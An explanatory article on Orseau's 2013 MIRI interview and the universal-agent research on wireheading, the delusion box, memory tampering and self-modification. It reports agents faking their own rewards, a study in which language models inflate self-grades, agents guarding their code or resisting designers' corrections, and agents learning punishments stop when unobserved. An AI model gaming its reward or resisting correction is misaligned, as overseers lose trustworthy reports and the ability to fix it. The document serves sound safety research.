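# MIRI's 2013 interview with Laurent Orseau on universal agents and AGI safety

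## The 2013 interview and the idealized agents it discusses

*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* is an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published on 6 September 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Orseau, a computer scientist in Paris, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could learn and solve problems across as wide a range of tasks as a person can. They discussed AGI through idealized agents, which are exact mathematical definitions of a perfect learner and planner that no computer could run in full. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, described in a 2005 book. MIRI (2013) listed the interview in its newsletter four days later, with an extract from Orseau's remarks on the agent's place in the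 physical world.

Orseau had been an associate professor at AgroParisTech, a graduate school for agronomy and the life sciences, since 2007, the year he received his doctorate. His stated goal was a practical theory of AGI. He had done much of the work under discussion with Mark Ring, a researcher at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. In 2011 the two won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for a pair of papers at the Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. According to AGI-11's *Prizes* page, the organizers saw the papers as a step from the abstract mathematics of AGI toward systems that people build and place in the world. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers an agent that can rewrite its own code while the environment can read that code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) lets the environment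 write to the code as well, and gives the agent a way to fake its own inputs. At the 2012 conference in Oxford, Orseau and Ring shared the Kurzweil Award for Best AGI Idea with a paper on attention mechanisms from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute.

Muehlhauser asked four questions. The first was why a knowledge-seeking agent would not wirehead when other agents would. An agent wireheads when it takes control of its reward signal to obtain high reward instead of doing the intended task. Orseau replied that an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant. Muehlhauser then asked what was "Cartesian" about the standard model of an agent, a reference to Descartes' separation of mind from matter, and how two 2012 papers by Orseau and Ring, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* and *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, had addressed it. Orseau said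 the standard model puts the agent's mind outside the world, while a real program is part of the world and is computed by it. Asked whether AIXI and its scaled-down versions offer a plausible path to real AGI, he said yes but warned that efficient approximations would need several new ideas. Asked last about rival approaches, he expressed little long-run confidence in cognitive architectures, which are engineered models of a whole mind. He admired the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change an improvement, but thought the search for proofs would take too much computation. He also named several branches of machine learning that researchers could push toward AGI, including "recurrent deep neural networks".

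Catastrophe and the problem of giving a machine human values were central to MIRI's work, but the discussion leaves out both and covers safety only as a set of ways in which an ideal agent goes wrong. The agent may fake its rewards. An early version of the knowledge-seeking agent may watch a detuned television forever because it mistakes noise for information. Someone may tamper with the agent's memory, and Orseau expected future AGIs to face an enormous number of such attempts. These are all claims about how an agent behaves given its definition, so most of what follows depends on that definition.

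### The agent-environment framework

In the agent-environment framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment uses it to produce an observation, and the agent uses the observation to choose its next action. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. A numerical reward may arrive with the observation. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, for example, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

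The history, written h, is the full record of actions and observations so far. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, and in this theory the rule takes the whole history as input. Many practical learning methods instead use a description of the current state and assume that it contains everything relevant, an assumption the theory of AIXI does not make. The theory also has no restarts, so early mistakes can permanently ruin an agent's prospects.

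The agent and its environment exchange only actions and observations. The agent's computation happens outside the environment, so nothing in the environment can read it, slow it down or alter it. Orseau granted that this separation is very useful in practice because it avoids many complications of real life, but he and Ring wanted to confront those complications.

### The universal prior

The agent does not know which environment it faces. The theory therefore treats every possible environment as a computer program, q, which takes actions as input and outputs observations. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it outputs exactly the observations that the history records.

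The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, spreads belief over all these programs and gives more weight to the shorter ones. A program of |q| bits has the weight 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter credits the idea to two older maxims: Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham that one should prefer the simplest. The weight of a history is the total weight of the programs consistent with it:

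ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every program q consistent with h

Each new observation rules out some programs, which drop out of the sum, while the rest keep their relative weights. No other learning mechanism is needed. The probability of a particular next observation is the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it, divided by the total weight of all remaining programs. This also covers random environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

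A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Hutter's definition allows any reasonable universal machine as the reference, so the universal prior is a family of priors, one for each machine.

### The universal agent and AIXI

A universal agent plans optimally under such a prior. Ring and Orseau write the prior as ρ, to leave room for others besides ξ, and specify the agent by two further functions together with its sets of possible actions and observations. The utility function, u, assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each history and so defines what the agent pursues. The horizon function, w(t, k), is the weight that an agent deciding at time t places on utility at step k, and so defines how far ahead it looks. The agent then acts by three rules:

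(1) choose the action a with the highest v(ha)

(2) v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

(3) v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here ha is the history h with the action a added, hao is ha with the observation o added, and |h| is the length of the history. Rule 3 gives the value of a history as its utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action available from there. Rule 2 gives the value of an action as an average over every observation that might follow it, using probabilities from the prior. Each rule uses the other, so the calculation covers every possible future, much as a chess program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's reply, except that the opponent is replaced by an average over environments. The agent picks the action whose possible futures, weighted by the prior, have the highest expected utility.

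Changing u and w produces different agents. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, with w(t, k) = 2^(t−k), so success one step later is worth half as much. Their prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as the agent rules out environments.

AIXI is the case in which the utility u(h) is the reward in the most recent observation and the prior is ξ. Each observation consists of a reward and other information about the environment. The horizon function is 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 after that, so AIXI maximizes the total reward it expects over those steps. Hutter's one-line formula differs slightly, because it sums rewards to the end of a fixed lifetime, while Ring and Orseau use a window that moves forward with the agent.

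Nobody can run this calculation, because it ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify all of those. Hutter describes AIXI as only "limit-computable", which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nothing marks when they have settled. He regards AIXI more as a theory or formal definition than as an algorithm.

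### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two buttons and only two candidate environments, P and Q. The shortest program for Q is one bit longer than the shortest program for P. Q therefore has half the weight of P, and the probabilities are 2/3 for P and 1/3 for Q. The buttons pay these rewards:

| | In P (probability 2/3) | In Q (probability 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Left button | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right button | 0 | 1 |

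If the agent looks only one step ahead, the left button is worth 0.4. The right button is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33, so the agent presses left. It learns nothing from this, because the left button gives the same reward in both environments.

With a horizon of two steps, the agent presses right first instead. If it pressed left first, it would learn nothing about which environment it is in, so its best second move would be left again, for a total of 0.8. Pressing right first reveals the environment. If it is P, the agent gets 0, switches to left and ends with 0.4. If it is Q, the agent gets 1, presses right again and ends with 2. The expected total is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93, which is more than 0.8.

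If the reward is 0, Q is ruled out because it predicted 1. The probability of P then rises from 2/3 to 1, and the agent presses left from then on. Although its utility function contains only reward, the agent ran an experiment because it still had time to use the result. With the shorter horizon, the information had no value.

### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

Ring and Orseau's short answer, in a footnote, is that only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for reasoning about the limits of agents that people could build. This matters most when explaining failures. A real machine may do badly because it reasons poorly, in which case more computing power may help. A universal agent makes no reasoning errors, though it can still be ignorant of its environment, as in the example above. If it goes wrong even after it has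 learned what it needs, the fault must lie in its utility function, its horizon, its prior or the framework around it. More computing power fixes none of these, and if the fault is in the utility function, it only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, defend this kind of work by comparing it to computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", which later researchers addressed. Muehlhauser and Hibbard hope that formal agents will similarly expose safety problems before anyone builds systems that have them. They acknowledge that some experts do not expect approximations of AIXI to lead to human-level AI, but their argument requires only an agent specified precisely enough to prove things about. They add that the argument does not require infinite computing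 power, because variants of AIXI for a world with a finite amount of information are computable in principle.

In his 2012 survey, Hutter asks how a robot with AIXI for a brain would behave in human society, including whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. He guesses that it probably would not, since an early death would cut its long-term reward, but he refers the reader to Ring and Orseau, who had argued the opposite for reward-driven agents in general. Because the agent is defined exactly, either side can write down the assumptions behind the disagreement, such as whether the agent risks anything by taking the drug.

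Chess best illustrates the method's limits. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, recounts that Claude Shannon described in 1950 how to play perfect chess by searching every line of play, a search too large for any computer to finish. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, after several more basic insights. A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can therefore be far from usable. But someone who cannot describe even such a solution does not yet understand the problem. Edgar Allan Poe lacked that understanding when he argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess.

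According to the same article, mistakes in an unbounded program easily go unnoticed because nobody can run it, and a simplification may remove the difficulty under study. The second concern applies to AIXI, which is defined so that nothing in the world can affect the agent's computation. If an ideal agent has a fault, more computing power alone won't fix it, but a weaker machine may not have the same fault, since it may never discover the shortcut that a perfect planner would find.

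Orseau later worked on the safety of agents closer to those used in practice. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) introduces him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-author, with Stuart Armstrong, of a paper on agents that do not learn to resist interruption. He later co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) and, with Leike, Martic and colleagues, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).

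In the interview, Orseau took three positions that later work has tested. He held that an agent that seeks knowledge will not fake its own inputs, that a theory of AGI must treat the agent as part of the world that computes it, and that AIXI is the right starting point for AGI research. He thought nobody could seriously hope to tackle AGI without understanding what an achievement AIXI is. The second and third positions are in some tension, because Hutter defined AIXI within the framework that Orseau and Ring wanted to replace. The first is the most specific, and Orseau was careful about its scope, saying he was "not 100% sure" that knowledge seeking was the only interesting goal an agent could not fake.

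## Does seeking knowledge stop an agent from faking its own inputs?

Orseau's case for knowledge seeking rests on his claim that an agent can fake a reward but cannot fake new knowledge. In MIRI's interview, he added that knowledge seeking removes the dilemma every reward-driven learner faces over how to divide its time between using the best option it knows and looking for a better one. A knowledge seeker doesn't have to choose, because exploring is already its goal.

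### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled input tampering with a hypothetical device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. The box applies a function to each observation from the world before the agent receives it. At first the function changes nothing. Every action has two parts, one that goes to the world and one that reprograms the box, so the agent can alter its inputs at any time. The agent does not know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their arguments require.

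A reward seeker can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be its belief that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of not using it:

value of using the box > P × 1

value of not using it < P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The first line counts the reward as 0 if there turns out to be no box. The second counts it as a perfect 1 in that case. The agent must prefer the box once the first bound exceeds the second, which happens when P > 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or:

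P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, this threshold rises to about 0.91. Both estimates are biased against using the box, so the formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and it may switch earlier. For any r below 1, the threshold is also below 1, so an agent that becomes confident enough that the box exists will always use it.

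The goal seeker has no reward signal, but it judges success by its observations, and it can program the box to display them. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking success takes f steps and achieving it takes n, the agent uses the box no later than when P exceeds 2^(f−n). For a goal that takes one step to fake and four to achieve, P only needs to exceed 1/8. The prediction seeker programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, once it thinks a box probably exists. Both agents blind themselves this way, whereas the reward seeker can overwrite its reward and still see everything else. Ring and Orseau note that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not help, since faking counts as an improvement by the agent's own measure.

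The knowledge seeker's utility is −ρ(h), so it rises as the prior weight of the environments consistent with the agent's history falls. Faked observations cannot rule out any environment that contains a box, because in all of them the agent would see exactly what it programmed. Even random-looking digits would not help, since the agent supplied the program that generates them. Real observations can reduce the weight further, toward that of the true environment alone. An agent unsure whether the box exists might learn something by trying it once, but it would gain nothing by continuing. The argument assumes that nothing tampers with the agent's memory, because an agent that forgot its own program could be surprised by the output.

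The evidence for this last result is weaker than the evidence against the other agents. Ring and Orseau mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Their threshold for the reward seeker applies to an agent that is still learning, but their statement about the knowledge seeker covers only a version that already knows its environment and plans with that knowledge. This version's utility still counts what it rules out under the original prior. They also claim only that this agent will not use the box "consistently". They expected the learning version to behave the same way in the long run but did not prove it.

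### Mistaking noise for knowledge

Orseau developed the agent further in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), presenting it as a fully autonomous explorer that needs no teacher. He proved that, for a class of horizon functions, its behavior approaches the best possible for its goal. However, the agent works only in deterministic environments, and Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that its attraction to noise could well be called self-delusion too.

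The flaw comes from measuring knowledge by the improbability of the history. In a deterministic world, an agent fails to predict an observation only when it is ignorant of something, so an observation that surprises it also teaches it something. Noise can be surprising without teaching the agent anything. Suppose a screen shows flips of a coin that the agent already knows is fair, while a closed drawer contains a card marked with a fixed bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent has time either to watch ten flips or to open the drawer. Any particular sequence of ten flips has a probability of 1/1024, so watching them multiplies the history's probability by 1/1024, while opening the drawer multiplies it by only 1/2. The 2011 agent minimizes the history's probability, so it watches the screen and never opens the drawer.

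Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired this by changing what the agent counts as knowledge. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximizes expected information gain, the amount by which an observation changes its beliefs about which environment it is in. If w(q) is the agent's probability for environment q before the observation and w′(q) its probability afterwards, then:

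information gain = Σ w′(q) × log₂( w′(q) / w(q) ), summed over every environment q

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old, hence the "KL" in the name. The agent is certain that the coin is fair both before and after ten flips, so each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the gain is 0 bits. Opening the drawer raises one of two equally likely possibilities from probability 1/2 to 1, a gain of log₂(1 / ½), or 1 bit, so the repaired agent opens it.

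The new agent will still flip a coin when it can learn something from the result. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the first flip has an expected gain of about 0.31 bits. The gain shrinks as the agent becomes surer which coin it has, and other parts of the world then become more attractive. Orseau expected the new agent to move between sources of information in this way, whereas the old one might have fixed on a single source.

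KL-KSA works for any countable set of random environments and any prior over them, including the set of all computable ones with a version of the universal prior. Orseau and colleagues showed that it does not count noise as information, avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. In their toy experiments the agent behaved as the theory predicted.

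The result about untaken actions is the strongest of these. An ordinary Bayesian agent learns what follows from its own policy but may remain wrong about the alternatives. Leike and Hutter (2015) compared the two knowledge seekers in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* and credited only the 2013 agent with the ability to learn about the alternatives too. They also found that the 2011 agent could go wrong even without a noisy screen if the environment might stop before producing its next observation. In their example, one action gives a revealing answer 10% of the time, and another gives the same uninformative answer half the time. With unadjusted probabilities, the 2011 agent scores the first action at about 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second, which teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects the error.

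Neither agent is much harder to compute than AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that both agents have limit-computable policies that are arbitrarily close to optimal, as they had earlier proved for AIXI.

### Goals about the world

Orseau suggested that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that resists faking in this way. Bill Hibbard had already proposed another in a 2012 paper. His agent learns a model of the world, and its utility depends on the state of the world in that model. An agent that values a clean room gains nothing by showing itself a picture of one, because its model includes that it put the picture there. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts the delusion box as the natural way to extend wireheading to agents without rewards, and presents model-based utility as a way to avoid it. He compares it to his own reasons for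 not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, which he values now.

This agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard does not regard that as a special weakness. He argues that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and using it to dry its hair. But his reply does not cover a model that is wrong only about the agent's sensors, which is the kind of error that matters here.

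Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, formalize Hibbard's argument and identify a condition it needs. They divide the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else. If utility depends only on everything else, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensors. A utility function can refer to the state of the world and still fail this condition. For example, if it assigns high utility to states in which the reward sensor reads 1, the agent would fix the sensor at 1.

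Someone must also write the utility function, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. On its own this changes nothing, and they proved that the unconstrained agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward seeker. Their chess example shows why. The agent considers two possible utility functions:

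| | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|
| True function (probability 2/3) | 0 | −1 |
| Rival function (probability 1/3) | 0 | 1 |

The agent can fake evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy by losing on purpose and making its reward sensor always read 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position is possible only under the rival function, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values the loss at 1.

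Everitt and Hutter block this with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if two forecasts of its reward agree, one based on what its sensor will report and the other on its beliefs about the true utility function. If the sensor is fixed at 1, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 under the first forecast but 1/3 under the second, so the constraint rules out the action. With a working sensor, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. They proved that under this constraint the agent's calculation doesn't depend on the reward, only on the state of the world and the agent's current beliefs about what is valuable.

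They also tested the idea in a toy world with five underlying states, four sensor settings and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward seeker always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only among actions that passed the test, and for most parameter values these all left the sensor working properly. But the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensors work. How to build an agent that satisfies this assumption in general remains an open question. The constraint removes the incentive to tamper, but the agent could still tamper by accident. The agent must also give little weight to candidate utility functions that value the sensor reading itself.

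Taken literally, Orseau's tentative claim is wrong, because a utility function over an accurate model of the world is non-trivial and resists faking if it ignores the agent's sensors. Knowledge seeking still has one advantage, since the designer does not have to specify which parts of the world are sensors or which outcomes are good, the two hardest steps in the rival proposals. The drawback is that nobody can give a pure knowledge seeker a task.

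### Harm from exploration

An agent that never fakes its own inputs may still do damage while it investigates the world. The most exact form of this objection comes from research on reward learners that explore the way a knowledge seeker does. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) designed such a learner, called Inq. At each step Inq either collects reward or explores as KL-KSA would, and it is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They proved that its performance approaches the best possible from its current position in every computable environment, provided that it does not become ever more farsighted. This standard is called strong asymptotic optimality, and nobody had known before whether any agent could meet it.

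A year later, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the same researchers (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that, for any event, an agent with this guarantee will with probability 1 either cause it or reach a point after which it can no longer readily do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or "incapacitated". The theorem assumes that the environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, but the same happens to existing agents of this kind even without that assumption.

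The proof relies on the fact that, however often an action has failed, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far and gives maximum reward forever after one more attempt. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must do well in that one too, so it has to keep trying every course of action. If a dangerous course has at least a 1% chance of disaster each time, the chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is less than 0.7%. Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always recover from its mistakes.

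The theorem covers any event that the agent's history can capture, including injury to a bystander as well as the agent's own destruction. It concerns reward learners, so it does not directly apply to KL-KSA, which avoids traps because they would end its learning. But harming people need not end its learning, and its utility function does not penalize an informative experiment for hurting someone. Inq at least explores less as there is less left to learn, whereas a pure knowledge seeker has no other goal to turn to.

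Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent, Mentee, that uses information gain only to decide when to explore. It then hands control to a mentor, possibly a human, who decides how. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. This protects people only if the mentor can be trusted not to explore recklessly.

### Language models that grade themselves

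Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the reward half of the theory on language models. They first proved that if an agent can always take an action that guarantees the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most some r below 1 per step, then faking beats honest work by at least 1 − r. This corresponds to Ring and Orseau's threshold for an agent already certain that the box exists.

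They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, an external score set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so only the link between grade and reward differed.

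On summarization, the self-graded Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control. The gap between average grade and average accuracy reached about 0.92 on summarization and about 0.20 on sentiment. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so faking grades did not always replace doing the task.

Much of the summarization gap had a cause other than wireheading. The gap was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward, which leaves roughly 0.37 for the effect of the reward. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the scoring. In the honest condition, the gaps were near zero or negative on arithmetic and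 sentiment, where right answers are clear, which fits this explanation.

The experiment supports the prediction that training a learner on a reward it controls leads it to inflate that reward. It does not test how a planner would discover the box, because the researchers connected the grade to the reward themselves and training reinforced whatever scored well. No condition included a knowledge seeker or a model-based utility function, so the study can't settle the disagreement between Orseau and Hibbard. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even without a direct reward, for instance to influence whether a company deploys them.

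### Reward, or any goal defined on inputs?

The goal seeker and the prediction seeker use the delusion box even though they receive no reward, because both judge success by what they observe. But a goal defined on inputs does not always make an agent vulnerable. The knowledge seeker's utility depends entirely on its history, and it has no lasting use for the box. Defining the goal on the outside world does not guarantee safety either, as with Everitt and Hutter's agent that values a sensor reading.

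An agent has a reason to fake its inputs if it expects to raise its utility by changing only what reaches its sensors. This is possible when utility comes from reward, observed goals or successful predictions. Hibbard's agent gains nothing by it because its utility does not depend on what its sensors receive, but this approach requires a model that correctly separates the sensors from the world, and someone to specify what to value in that world. Orseau's knowledge seeker requires neither, since an input it chose itself carries no information, but the designer has no way to tell it what it must not disturb for the sake of learning.

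## Agents that the world can alter and that the world computes

The delusion box leaves only an agent's inputs open to change and otherwise keeps the agent separate from the world, as the agent-environment framework does. Orseau's second position is that a theory of AGI must drop that separation, because the world will store and compute any real program and may also change it. He told Muehlhauser that this was in a sense obvious, and familiar to anyone who works with robots, but that as far as he knew nobody had built it into the theory before.

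### The falling anvil

The usual example in this dispute is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Orseau said that the standard framework can handle part of the problem. If the robot's sensors and limbs count as part of the environment, the agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy them, leaving it unable to act or to receive information or reward. He thought the framework fairly safe as long as the brain never breaks or ages and no drug, heat, acceleration or magnetic field can affect it. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may compute differently from how it expects, and so act differently.

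*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a mock dialogue based partly on arguments by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, focuses on the agent's brain. AIXI's equation assumes that its future actions will always come from its own calculation on its own history. Its hypotheses cannot contradict this, because they describe only what the environment sends back. If engineers attached a scanner that read the robot's transistors and added the readings to its observations, AIXI would learn to predict the readings but would never conclude that damage to the transistors could change how it reasons. In a comment, Bensinger added that AIXI can consider every hypothesis about the physical world, but not every hypothesis about where it is in that world.

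Trainers might try to teach AIXI caution by lowering its reward as it approaches a cliff. Bensinger raises three problems with this. AIXI learns only what the trainers consider dangerous, so it doesn't learn to avoid dangers they haven't foreseen. It may expect a large reward at the bottom to outweigh the small punishments on the way. It may also learn that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button.

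Three AIXI researchers commented on Bensinger's argument, and he posted their replies anonymously. One saw no real difference between the end of all observations and an endless black screen with the lowest reward, which AIXI can predict. The researcher added that any learner might drop the anvil before learning what anvils do, and that AIXI can treat damage to its chip as a change in what its actions cause. For example, if the command to raise the left arm starts to raise the right one at step 718, AIXI just has another environment to learn. The researcher conceded that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but doubted that any agent can.

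If this reply is right, AIXI can be wrong about what an anvil does to its reasoning and still avoid the anvil, if it gives the bad outcome enough probability. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied that probability in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some programs in AIXI's prior never produce their next output, so its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die at that step. They proved that, for a reward-maximizing agent, dying in this sense is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its other rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behavior, but here it can make the agent suicidal.

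AIXI can therefore represent its own death, contrary to what Bensinger wrote, but it may badly misjudge the risk. Suppose an agent that learns as AIXI does initially gives equal probability to a safe world and a world with a 10% risk of death at every step. After it survives 10 steps, its probability for the risky world falls from 50% to about 26%, and after 50 steps it is about 0.5%. This happens even if the risk is real, because the agent can never observe its own death, the only event that would raise that probability. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls to zero as it survives, whatever the true risk. An agent that always avoids a cliff can keep believing that the fall would kill it, because avoiding the cliff provides no evidence either way.

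Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who has discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, reported Hutter's view in a comment on Bensinger's post. Hutter does not expect the problem to matter in practice, because AIXI would build a model of its hardware by watching itself through its camera, much as people see their own hands writing. This model may leave out the hardware that produces and stores AIXI's actions, which is the part that worries Bensinger.

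Standard AIXI accepts its recorded actions as given, even those caused by tampering. Wyeth later proposed a fix, a version that recomputes what it would have done at each earlier step. If engineers harmlessly disturb this agent's chip, it can see through its camera that the arm did something it did not intend, and learn that interfering with the chip corrupts its actions. It can then infer that an anvil might corrupt them permanently. But the agent still has no hypothesis in which the chip makes its choices. Wyeth's argument also requires the ideal choices to be computed correctly, which no physical chip can do.

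The repair also leaves a gap that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world that contains a second AIXI may match none of the first one's hypotheses. In that case, guarantees that assume the true environment is among those hypotheses no longer apply.

### When the agent's code can change

Ring and Orseau went further and let the world read and write the agent's code, although a separate, infinitely fast computer still ran it. They defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. They argued that an optimal reward seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like this agent.

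The argument relies on two special conditions. First, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and programs the box to report a reward of 0. Second, the rest of the observation has room for everything the world sends, so the agent can fake its reward and still detect approaching danger. While its code is intact, the optimal agent makes the box report 1 at every step. If the world replaces the code, the simpleton gets 0 at every step. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two utility functions are the same. The agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

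The first condition matters because if the replacement code also made the box report 1, the reward seeker would have no reason to protect its original code. The argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau expected a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. Hutter had guessed that AIXI would avoid drugs because dying early would mean losing future reward. In this setting, the same concern for future reward leads the agent to take the drug, which here is the box, and then guard itself against interference.

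The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder choice, because the box keeps them from seeing threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge seeker also needs to protect its code, but survival is not enough, because it still has to find something new to learn.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent would choose to rewrite itself. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games with its present goal and almost none with the new one, since every move would then satisfy it equally. Three kinds of agent would value the options differently:

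| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges the future by whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant: judges by its current goal and assumes its current policy will keep choosing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic: judges by its current goal and foresees that the new policy will choose | 0.6 | about 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might ruin itself by accident, and Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on a dualist view are typically ignorant. They proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes, meaning that every later policy it adopts serves its original goal as well as the first would have. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current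 utility function.

The proof assumes the agent already knows what each modification will do. It covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes someone else makes, and it does not rule out the agent faking its inputs. A serious drawback of the realistic agent is that it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong goal.

### When the agent's memory can change

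In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring kept the agent's code fixed but let the world rewrite the agent's record of its past. An agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But suppose the world lets the history grow by ten entries, deletes the last five, and changes the final observation that remains. The agent would still have taken every recorded action, because each depends only on earlier entries, which are unchanged. The agent therefore doesn't notice the change, and the world can repeat the process forever.

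With a reliable clock, an agent could detect the missing steps, but not a forged history of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that the world can still fool a reward seeker or a prediction seeker any number of times, because in some environments these agents settle into predictable behavior, and a world that can predict their actions can include those actions in a forged history. They argue that nobody can consistently predict a knowledge seeker, so the world can fool it only a finite number of times. They don't prove this, and they acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out forgeries made by systematically transforming the real history.

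They proved that an agent in such a world may need to act at random. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and chooses using only what is in its memory. After each of the first two steps, the world sets the agent's memory to the same blank state and gives no reward. It also keeps its own record of the button the agent pressed at step two. From step three on, the world gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses the other button. If the agent presses the same button, the world gives a reward of 0 and restores the blank memory.

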